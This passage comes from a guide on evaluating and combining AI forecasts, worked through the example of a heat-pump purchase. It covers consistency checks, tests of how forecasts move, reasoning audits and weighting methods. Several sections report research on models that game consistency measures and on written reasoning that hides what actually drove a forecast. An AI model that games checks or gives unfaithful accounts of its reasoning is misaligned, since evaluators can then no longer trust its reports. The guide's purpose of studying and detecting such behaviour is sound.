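A mechanical repair is guaranteed to improve the average score slightly, but it may worsen the score on the question that matters. Suppose the association changes the pump answers from 80% and 30% to 75% and 25%. If few pumps fail, the Brier score on the second question improves from 0.09 to 0.0625, but the score on the original question worsens from 0.04 to 0.0625, so the average improves by 0.0025. If many pumps fail, the average improves by the same amount, but the gain comes from the original question.

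Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair the same forecasts, which GPT-5.1 had made for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. They also trained a small model to revise each forecast after reading the reasons for it.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% |
| The same method without the reasons | −2.7% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% |
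| GPT-5.1, told to make the numbers consistent without seeing the reasons | +4.0% |
| Average of ten runs, with no repair | −6.6% |

Reading the reasons made most of the difference. If the AI's 80% rests on the manufacturer's laboratory tests and its 30% on failures in similar homes, a reviewer can ask which evidence is stronger. ("Checking the reasons the AI gives" takes this up.)

Consistency itself added little to accuracy. The improvement was 9.7% when Yuan and colleagues removed the goal of consistency from the training, and 8.9% when they gave the model ten runs of the same question instead of related questions. Neither these figures nor the 6.6% from simple averaging differed significantly from the original 9.3%. The improvement seems to come mostly from combining more evidence about each question.

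So the association has no good reason to replace 80% with 75% just because 75% makes the numbers add up. Until its engineers have looked at the reasons, it can treat the AI's forecast as a range from 70% to 80% and check whether its decision would be the same across that range.

### Checking how forecasts change

The association can also ask the AI the same question every few months and check the revisions. A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. If it expects to give a higher probability next month, it should raise its current one.

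Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. Let p be the current forecast and p′ the next one. Because p′ equals p on average:

average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

The left side is the expected squared movement. On the right, p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster's expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds over any number of revisions, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that it holds whatever process produces the evidence.

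For a forecast that starts at 30%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and it reaches zero when the question resolves, so the squared movements should add up to 0.21 on average. If the forecast stays at 30% until the answer arrives, it rises by 0.7 three times in ten and falls by 0.3 seven times in ten, so the average squared movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If evidence arrives gradually, the squares of many smaller movements should add up to the same total on average.

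The pump forecast starts at 80%, so its squared movements should add up to 0.16 by 2038 on average. The association can use the test long before then. Suppose it asks the AI the same 200 long-range questions every quarter, and a typical forecast goes from 80% to 70%, back to 80%, down to 70% and back to 80%. The total squared movement is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, but uncertainty has not fallen. Mixed news could justify one such path. If squared movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by this much on average across many independent questions, the AI would be overreacting to news or varying its answers at random.

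Random variation is easy to mistake for overreaction. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, every revision adds an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the squared movement. Four revisions add 0.02, half of the 0.04 in the example. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational forecaster, added random errors to its stated probabilities and found that the test falsely detected excess movement. They derived a correction that removed this error. The association can reduce the random variation by averaging repeated answers each time it asks for a forecast.

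Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected test to five language models that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each ingredient of being in the best combination. All five models' beliefs moved more than their falling uncertainty justified. They moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

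Models can also have the opposite fault. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how it will revise that belief. It shouldn't, but models tended to move further in the direction they already favoured, and those that did so more had worse Brier scores. Random errors can't easily explain this, because they would make models appear to move back towards the middle. Many of these models were only reasoning further about a question, whereas Akke and colleagues gave theirs a stream of experimental results.

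The association may therefore want to test how a model revises its forecasts with and without new evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which a model makes a forecast and then forecasts again on a later date with a relevant news report added.

Rational forecasts can drift steadily in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a rational forecast can be likely to rise a little, with a small chance of falling a lot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a design flaw in the pump will come to light next year, which would cut the forecast from 80% to 10%. If no flaw appears, the forecast should rise to about 84%, since 0.95 × 83.7% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 80%. If several years pass without a flaw appearing, the AI's forecasts would have risen each year, and the AI would seem too slow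 to update. Rare large falls would balance these rises, but only in a sample big enough to include some. Two hundred questions about the same pump wouldn't be enough, because one flaw would affect them all.

### How a bad forecaster can pass

An AI that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, implication and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the movement test, because its forecast and uncertainty stay the same until a question resolves, when the squared movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25. It fails the conditional check because it gives 0.5 to both events happening, while its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That may be one reason the conditional check tracked accuracy best in the 2024 experiment. The association should use several kinds of check and also check whether the AI gives different answers to questions that deserve them.

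A more capable AI can be consistently wrong. Suppose it assumes that the manufacturer's laboratory tests represent ordinary homes. It might then give an 80% chance that the pump lasts 12 years, an 88% chance that it lasts 10, and a 20% chance that it fails before 12. These forecasts fit together, but they are all too optimistic if the homes have harder water than the laboratory. The engineers could build an equally consistent set of forecasts around 60%. Consistency checks can't settle which set is right, even though the choice of pump depends on it.

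FutureSearch argues that this danger is limited because a false but coherent picture requires many individually reasonable forecasts to be wrong in the same direction. But one false assumption can cause that if the forecasts share it, and twelve-year forecasts about a single pump share many assumptions.

Developers can also train an AI to pass consistency checks. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the trader's profit as a training signal, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better. Yuan and colleagues found that when GPT-5.1 made the numbers consistent without seeing the reasons behind them, it removed every contradiction they measured but made the forecasts less accurate. A vendor could make the same kind of repair before showing a customer the forecasts. The association should ask for the forecasts from before any such repair,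 and write its own related questions instead of using a published set.

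## Checking the reasons the AI gives

The AI gave an 80% chance that few pumps fail, but its answer to the reversed question implied 70%. To choose between the two figures, the association's engineers can look at the explanation behind each one and ask:

- Are the facts in it true?
- If they are true, do they support the number?
- Did the AI reach the number because of them?

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 explanations of football forecasts by what they mentioned, such as injuries, recent form or betting odds. It warns that a mention doesn't show that a fact is correct, that the model used the source, or that the fact affected the forecast. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another. One model had search tools available but visibly used them for only 48.4% of its forecasts.

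### An audit in five steps

1. Open the sources for the few facts that matter most. Check that they exist, support the claim and are recent enough.
2. Recompute any base rate from the original counts.
3. Ask the AI to restate what would count as "yes", including the units and the deadline, and compare its answer with the question.
4. Change one premise and see whether the forecast moves the right way.
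5. In a new session, ask for the strongest case against the forecast, and have someone who knows the subject judge it.

Suppose the AI bases its 80% on a laboratory test in which 2 of 100 pumps failed in 10,000 hours, or about four years of normal use. It assumes that the failure rate stays constant and predicts that about 6% will fail within 12 years. The engineers confirm the test result, but they know that pumps wear out. If the share of surviving pumps that fail doubles every four years, from 2% to 4% to 8%, about 13% will fail within 12 years, which is over the limit. The test result is consistent with either estimate, depending on how the pumps age.

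The AI's other answer, a 30% chance of too many failures, might be based on repair records from similar homes that have an older compressor. The engineers then have to decide whether those records are a worse guide than results from a laboratory with softer water than the association's homes. If they think the difference in water matters more, 70% is the better figure and the purchase only breaks even.

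To see whether the laboratory test really drives the 80%, the association can ask the question ten times with the real result and ten times with a made-up one in which 12 of the 100 pumps failed. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2 points. A fall from 80% to 60% would be far too large for chance. If the average stayed near 80%, the AI would be ignoring the evidence it cites. (Deleting the test result is a weaker check, because other evidence might justify the same forecast.)

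The opposing case should come from a new session because He and colleagues found that models tend to move further in the direction they already lean as they reason.

### Auditing the 7% forecast for 2040

FutureSearch's system gave Astral Codex Ten four reasons and 212 sources for its forecast of a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Nobody can check 212 sources for every forecast, but the four reasons are short enough to review.

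The AI begins with biology. More than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine research have failed, and experts in late 2025 did not expect a cold vaccine within five years. That expert opinion extends only to about 2030, so it doesn't cover the last decade of the forecast. The AI adds that infections with rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns. An auditor should check whether flu and other infections also fell only modestly, because the blog post describes the question once as being about colds and once as being about respiratory infections.

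The AI's next reason is the schedule of Intercept, the philanthropic project that prompted the question. Under its roadmap, products reach the market in five to seven years or more, and the AI concludes that this leaves little time for final trials, regulatory approval and mass use by 2040. But trials and approval normally come before a product goes on sale, so the AI may have counted the same delay twice. It also calls Intercept's budget of less than $500 million too small. The budget matters less if other funders contribute, and infections could halve without Intercept.

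The AI then doubts that people would use the products, since it expects few to take a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. It also cites a 2025 trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections. A trial can get that result because the treatment doesn't work or because the trial was too small to detect a useful effect, so the auditor needs to look up this trial's margin of error.

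The AI's last reason is that the United States has no routine count of colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate. This affects whether the question could resolve "yes", but not how often people fall ill. Suppose a real halving has a 14% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of being provable. Then 7% is the right forecast for the question, but a philanthropist deciding whether to fund the project would want the 14%. The human superforecaster's range of 5–10% also reflected an ambiguity in the question's wording.

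The four reasons support "unlikely" better than they support 7%. The AI lists requirements that must all be met but gives no probability for any of them. Four independent requirements with a 51% chance each would give about 7%, but 60% each would give 13% and 70% each would give 24%. Some of the obstacles also apply to alternative routes to the same goal, only one of which has to succeed. If vaccines, sprays and clean air each had an independent 10% chance of halving infections on its own, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

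The AI also calls a halving by 2040 an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". The auditor should ask whether the AI included the possibility of such acceleration in its 7% forecast. If it didn't, and acceleration has a 20% chance and would raise the probability of a halving to 30%, the overall forecast should be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 12%.

The AI suggested a follow-up question about a 25% reduction by 2035. That question would be a poor test, because the target is easier but the deadline is earlier, so the forecast could reasonably move either way. A 25% reduction by 2040 would be a better test, since its probability can't be lower than 7%.

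Anyone relying on the 7% forecast should know that the same reasons would fit a figure two or three times as high, though none of this shows that 7% is wrong.

### Common errors

Karkar and Chopra compared models' forecasts with and without recent news articles and described three ways the news misled the models. The first three rows of the table give their examples. The last two errors come from the experience of people who build forecasting bots.

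| Error | What happened | How it could affect the pump forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Overweighted rumour | A model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that called a rise "likely", it switched to "yes". | The AI treats talk of a recall as a recall |
| Drifting definition | Asked when applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open, a model with news articles took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show. | The AI counts every repair visit as a failure |
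| Recency bias | A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on a given day, then changed its answer after reading about record highs. | One mild winter outweighs ten years of records |
| Unit error | A bot lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units. | The AI reads 2% a year as 2% over 12 years |
| Open question treated as settled | Bots assumed that a question had already resolved and gave near-certain forecasts. | The AI assumes the pump has passed a test that is still running |

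Karkar and Chopra don't measure how often each error occurs. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1, gave no reasoning when the prompt asked for it, so there was none to audit.

Unit errors can do serious damage. The bot that lost 80 points on one question lost about 150 by missing ten others entirely. For the pumps, a 2% annual failure rate means about 22% fail within 12 years, so confusing the two figures would reverse the forecast. Unit errors are also among the easiest mistakes to find. About two-thirds of the winners in a 2025 bot tournament reviewed their systems' work by hand, and several builders reported catching unit and date errors that way.

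### Whether the reasons produced the number

Even if the AI's facts are true and its argument is sound, they don't show how it reached its forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI can write coherent steps and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. This is especially hard to notice in forecasting, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

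In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts of a small model trained for forecasting. In 460 cases, the removal moved the model's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, so an auditor could not have told from the explanations that the missing article mattered. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been due to chance.

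The model disclosed its use of false evidence far more often. When the researchers added a made-up article to each of 489 questions, the model treated the article as true and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and treated it as true without mentioning it in only 2.5%. Opening the cited sources would therefore have exposed most of these errors, but the forecasts would have looked well supported to anyone who read only the reasoning.

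A larger model from the same family had mostly settled on its answer before it started to reason. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer when Sarfati and colleagues made it answer immediately as it usually gave after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. An answer that comes first can still be based on the evidence, but the explanation is then partly an after-the-fact justification. This is a good reason to trust the changed-premise test more than a close reading of the explanation, because the test compares the AI's inputs with its outputs.

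Both models were small by current standards, and leading models may behave differently. But the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity in the small model to estimate whether its answer was correct. When they changed the evidence, shifts in this estimate tracked shifts in the forecast much better than changes in the written reasoning did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.22). The association can't run this test on a system it only rents, but it can ask the vendor whether anyone has run it.

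### Using another model as the auditor

A second AI could read every explanation at little cost. Most of the evidence on how well models spot bad forecasts comes from tests using charts. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five models graphs of past data and a forecast, after deliberately spoiling half of the forecasts. The best model had an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.97 for a human expert. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed faults and false alarms lower it.) In a related test with sales promotions, the models had most trouble noticing that a forecast had left out an expected jump in sales.

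Given the same instructions, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 2% of 1,000 real retail forecasts as unreasonable, and Claude Opus 4 flagged nearly 40%. The flags were informative, since the typical error of flagged forecasts was 17% to 74% higher than that of the rest, depending on the model. But every model also passed some very poor forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) comes closer to the association's problem. In that study, a model graded written forecasts on how well the forecaster chose sources, extracted and combined evidence, matched the prediction to the reasoning and recognised uncertainty. On 170 forecasts, its grades differed from human raters' grades by an average of less than half a point out of 4. This shows that a model can imitate human graders, but not that either can tell which forecasts will be accurate.

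The association could use a second model to decide which explanations its engineers should read first. It shouldn't treat an explanation as approved just because the second model didn't flag it, especially since the worst fault in the pump forecast might be something the AI left out.

### Why persuasive reasons are weak evidence

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the explanations people wrote for 55,463 forecasts with the results of those forecasts, which came from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation on 60 features, such as statistical reasoning and extreme confidence, and a statistical model combined the scores into one measure of quality.

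The correlation between the quality of a forecast's explanation and the forecast's accuracy was 0.19. If both followed bell curves, the better-explained of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Quality predicted accuracy mainly among the worst explanations. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine groups by quality, average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

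Human readers judged the explanations less well than the AI-based measure did. Tournament participants rated 5,190 of them without seeing the probabilities, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, against 0.23 for the AI-based measure. Readers gave longer explanations higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62), though length had almost no correlation with accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast after adjusting for the other features, but it barely affected the ratings. In a second study, readers did slightly better than the AI-based measure on individual forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), though they still favoured longer explanations.

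People wrote all these explanations, so the results may be weaker for AI. A careless person often writes a careless explanation, but a language model can write a detailed, balanced one for almost any number. Training that rewards long-range answers for looking good would make this worse. The association can at least remove the effect of length by asking for 200 words in every explanation.

### How far an audit should change trust

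A factual slip that doesn't affect the forecast needs only a correction. If a key fact is false or the AI has misread the question, the association should discard the forecast and ask again. The association should trust the system less if the fault is likely to recur, for example if the AI cites sources that don't support its claim, repeats a unit error after a correction, or gives the same forecast when its main premise is reversed. The last is the most serious, because the engineers can then no longer use the AI's explanations to learn what its forecasts depend on.

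A clean audit should raise trust only a little, because bad long-range forecasts can also come with true facts and sensible arguments. Suppose 90% of good forecasts pass the audit, but so do 75% of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad forecasts, 165 pass, and 90 of those are good. Passing raises the chance that a forecast is good from 50% to about 55%, while failing lowers it to about 29%, since 10 of the 35 forecasts that fail are good.

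The association can replace these invented pass rates with its own. Before the 300 short-range questions resolve, the engineers can audit the AI's explanations for a random sample, and later compare the Brier scores of the forecasts that passed with those that failed. If the scores are about the same, the association should stop treating a passed audit as evidence of accuracy.

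## Weighting AI and human forecasts when the AI has no track record

Suppose the AI's forecast stands at 80% after the engineers' review, and the engineers still say 60%. The association has audited the AI on short-range questions but has never seen one of its 12-year forecasts resolve. If the association adopts only one of the two forecasts, it might choose the less accurate one. Averaging them avoids the worse score, but also gives up the chance of the better one.

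### What an average guarantees

Call the two forecasts a and b, their average m, and the outcome y (1 or 0). Each forecast lies half the difference away from the average, so the two errors are (m − y) + (a − b)/2 and (m − y) − (a − b)/2. If we square both errors and take the mean, the cross terms cancel, which leaves (m − y)² + (a − b)²/4. Rearranging gives:

(m − y)² = ((a − y)² + (b − y)²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

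The Brier score of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their Brier scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, the average scores 0.2²/4 = 0.01 lower than the mean of the two scores.

| Outcome | AI (80%) | Engineers (60%) | Mean of the two scores | Average forecast (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a tenth fail | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
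| A tenth or more fail | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Averaging the AI and human forecasts gives a Brier score (where lower is better) at least as good as the expected score from picking one of the two by coin toss. On a single yes-or-no question, the average can't beat the better forecast because it always lies between the two. Over many questions, it can beat both forecasters if each is closer on some of them. Suppose two pump models both last, and the AI gave them 90% and 50% chances of lasting while the engineers gave them 50% and 90%. Each side scores 0.13, and the average forecast, 70% for both pumps, scores 0.09.

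The identity implies that averaging beats the better forecaster when the mean squared difference between the forecasts is more than twice the gap between the two Brier scores. The AI scored 0.222 in the audit. If the engineers scored 0.21, the gap is 0.012, so averaging would beat the engineers alone if their forecasts typically differed from the AI's by more than √0.024, or about 15 percentage points.

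Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general version for any number of forecasts, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. This result does not prove that disagreement is good in itself because, as Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, nobody can change the disagreement while holding everything else fixed. If the AI had said 100% instead of 80%, the reduction would have grown from 0.01 to 0.04, but the average's score would have worsened from 0.49 to 0.64 if many pumps then failed.

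### The best weights, if anyone knew them

Equal weights aren't always the best ones. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts of a quantity, such as the percentage of pumps that will fail. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the AI's and the engineers' errors, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. If neither side is biased, the best weight for the AI is:

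w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The engineers get the rest. The table assumes typical errors of 3 percentage points for the AI and 4 for the engineers.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the AI | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.28 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, even an equally weighted average of the two forecasts is clearly more accurate than the AI's alone. At a correlation of 0.75, the engineers' error amounts to the AI's error plus extra noise, so including their forecast doesn't improve accuracy.

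*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, shows that if the two sides are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors. The association doesn't know either side's error over 12 years, so there is a case for starting at 50:50 unless it has some reason to think one side is more accurate.

Equal weights are hard to beat even for forecasters with plenty of data. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research in which simple averages often did better than sophisticated weights that should in theory have been more accurate. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third on yearly data. One explanation, which *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses, is that people have to estimate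 the best weights from past errors, and mistakes in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it.

The association has no 12-year outcomes. In the table's middle row, it would need about nine independent ones before estimated weights started to beat equal weights. If the engineers' typical error were 3.3 points instead of 4, it would need about 80, because the best weights would then be closer to equal.

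*AIA Forecaster* (2025), which fitted weights for mixing an AI's forecasts with market prices, shows how uncertain such estimates can be. The mixture mentioned earlier, which improved on market prices, gave the AI about a third of the weight. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079 (lower is better), so the mixture did slightly worse than the AI alone. The AI's estimated weight there was 87%, with a 95% range of 42% to 100%.

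Equal weighting is a hedge that does worst when one side is far less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 paper on a tournament in which people and AI models ranked new ventures, found no benefit from mixing the two. Combining the best human with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67 with the ventures' results, lower than the model's own. People learned which evaluators were best only from the results, and the association won't have comparable results until 2038.

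### When forecasters share their sources

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This halves the variance when the errors are independent but cuts it by only a tenth when ρ is 0.8. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between every pair is 0.8, even an unlimited number of equally accurate forecasters is worth only 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent ones.

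Forecasters who use the same sources make correlated errors. If the AI and the engineers both start from the manufacturer's laboratory tests, averaging their forecasts counts those tests twice and does not correct any flaw in them. If the engineers start from repair records instead, the average draws on both sources. Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators of a group of AI forecasts report how much the evidence behind the forecasts overlaps, as well as how different the models are. The association can show the overlap by listing the main sources behind each forecast and marking the shared ones.

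Asking an AI to think differently may not be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a prompt for "human-divergent reasoning", and in the results for one dataset the AI's errors still had a correlation of 0.985 with people's. Adding the AI's forecasts to calibrated human ones left the mean squared error at 0.154. (On yes-or-no questions, some correlation is unavoidable. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.)

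### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The association could average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probabilities. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%, and their average, 0.90, converts back to 71%. Each percentage point changes the expected gain from the new pump by £100,000, so switching formulas would turn a break-even purchase into a slightly profitable one. If the decision depends on which formula is used, the combined forecast is too close to break-even to settle it.

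The two methods differ more when one forecast is extreme. For forecasts of 99% and 60%, averaging the probabilities gives 79.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 92%. The higher figure is an advantage if the confident forecaster has good evidence. But if the event doesn't happen, the log-odds average gets a Brier score of 0.85, worse than the 0.67 mean of the two forecasters' scores. The identity's guarantee applies only to averages of probabilities. The audit suggested that the AI is overconfident, which is another reason to average probabilities here.

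Evidence from AI forecasts also leans toward averaging probabilities rather than log-odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of models. The average probability did at least as well as both models in 66% of cases, compared with 61% for the log-odds average. Douven combined ten cloud-based models on 94 questions and got Brier scores of 0.312 for the average probability, 0.343 for the median and 0.360 for the log-odds average. All three are worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score, so averaging probabilities may have done best there mainly because it stayed closer to 50%.

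### Extremizing

A combined forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two engineers with entirely different evidence each put it at 70%. Each has found evidence that favours the event by 7 to 3. Someone with both sets of evidence should multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 70%.

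Extremizing corrects an average forecast that is too close to 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random errors also pull averages towards 50%, because a forecast that should be 99% can be far too low but at most one percentage point too high.

One popular factor is √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. Without any new evidence about pumps, it would raise the pump's 71% to 83%, higher than both the AI's and the engineers' forecasts, and raise the expected gain to about £1.25 million.

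Results with AI forecasts are mixed. In *AIA Forecaster*, Platt scaling with a factor of √3 improved the Brier score of ten averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Yuan and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that paper, found that Platt scaling worsened their forecaster's score by 1.7%. Baron and colleagues sometimes found that the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. The best factor for the association's AI was also below 1, at 0.69 on its audit forecasts.

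Extremizing can also push a forecast the wrong way. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures a forecast's extremeness by its distance from the base rate instead of from 50%. If 60% of earlier pump models met the standard, a combined forecast of 71% is optimistic, and extremizing by a factor of √3 raises it to 78%. If 80% of them did, it is pessimistic, and the same factor lowers it to 63%.

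They also show that shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. If both engineers in the earlier example had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be the right forecast. The association doesn't know how much evidence its two sides share, so it should use the average without extremizing it.

### Pools of AI models

The association could instead ask several AI models and average their answers, which would be cheaper than consulting engineers. Even averaging repeated runs of one system helps a little. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and in a related test most of the gain came from the first five runs. But averaging repeated runs doesn't remove errors that the system makes every time.

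Combining models helps more when their errors differ. Aitchison and colleagues tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4, only the third most accurate on its own, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that the remaining models could make up for the loss of either one. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

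*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that models from the same developer make especially similar ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates and found no clear family effect, but the errors of different models still had a correlation of roughly 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. At that level, 15 equally good models provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones.

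Weak models can make a group less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they could outvote the others. The questions were exam-style with settled answers, but a popular misconception about compressors could mislead a group of forecasters in the same way.

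Weights fitted to past results can avoid some of this. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, fitted weights did at least as well as both models in 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for equal weights. They matched or beat the strongest single model, which was never part of the pair, in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for equal weights. Combining more than two or three models added little. But each set of weights was fitted to at least 500 or so resolved outcomes. Peng and colleagues also split their data at random, so closely related questions could fall on both sides of the split and make fitted weights look better than they would on new questions.

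Weighting models by their scores on old questions is risky because the models may remember the answers. In Douven's study of 15 models, the average of the small local models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the cloud models on a set made up mostly of older questions. The gap was 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weighting these models by their scores on the older questions would therefore have partly rewarded memory.

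Douven's best fitted weights scored 0.241 on the newer questions, which was better than any individual model but only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. The models had no access to search, so current forecasting systems should do better. Models with unusual errors tended to receive higher weights (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy had almost no relation to weight (−0.08). Both correlations are imprecise because there were only 15 models.

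For the pump, the engineers are probably the best available source of different errors. They have opened up compressors, and no AI model has.

### Collecting and combining the forecasts

1. Give the engineers and the AI the same written question.
2. Ask each engineer for a private probability, with reasons, before any of them sees a colleague's answer or the AI's. Keep the engineers' numbers out of the AI's prompt.
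3. Log every forecast with its date and main sources.
4. Combine the AI's runs into one number and the engineers' answers into another, then average the two. Otherwise ten runs of the AI would outvote three engineers.
5. If the two numbers differ by 15 points or more, or fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, find out why before using the average.
6. Let both sides revise once after they exchange reasons, and keep the original forecasts for scoring.
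7. Change the weights only on evidence agreed in advance.

The second step protects the independence that makes averaging worthwhile. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research in which people who saw each other's predictions became more alike and less accurate as a group. It warns that AI adds a new kind of influence, because many people can privately consult the same authoritative source. The engineers should therefore not ask any chatbot about the pump before they commit to a number. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise favours combining independent judgments over giving people the AI's advice. ("What experiments on human and AI forecasting together have found" covers the trials.)

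Exchanging reasons after forecasting may still help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise. Groups of different models improved their log scores by about 4%, though the result was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve.

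A large disagreement often means that one side has made a mistake or has information the other lacks, and an average would hide either. If a unit error led the AI to forecast 99%, averaging with the engineers' 60% would give a plausible-looking 79.5%. *AIA Forecaster* offers some evidence for investigating disagreements instead. When a supervising model searched for new information to settle disagreements among ten forecasts, the Brier score was 0.1125, against 0.1140 for the plain average (lower is better). When a model only reasoned over the ten forecasts, the score was 0.1168, and when it picked one as the best, 0.1191.

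The pump forecasts meet both conditions in the fifth step. If the engineers said 60% only because six in ten earlier models met the standard, they have no evidence against this pump in particular, and the AI's laboratory results might justify changing their forecast. If they said 60% because they know what hard water does to this type of compressor, the AI should forecast again with that information.

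If the disagreement remains, the association keeps the weights equal and the forecast at 70%. Moving ten points of weight to either side would change the forecast by only two percentage points, but at break-even that would decide the purchase. The association should therefore change the weights only on the basis of scores from similar questions, with similar horizons, that both sides answered. "Updating trust by Bayes' rule as outcomes arrive" shows how much to change them.

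## What experiments on human and AI forecasting together have found

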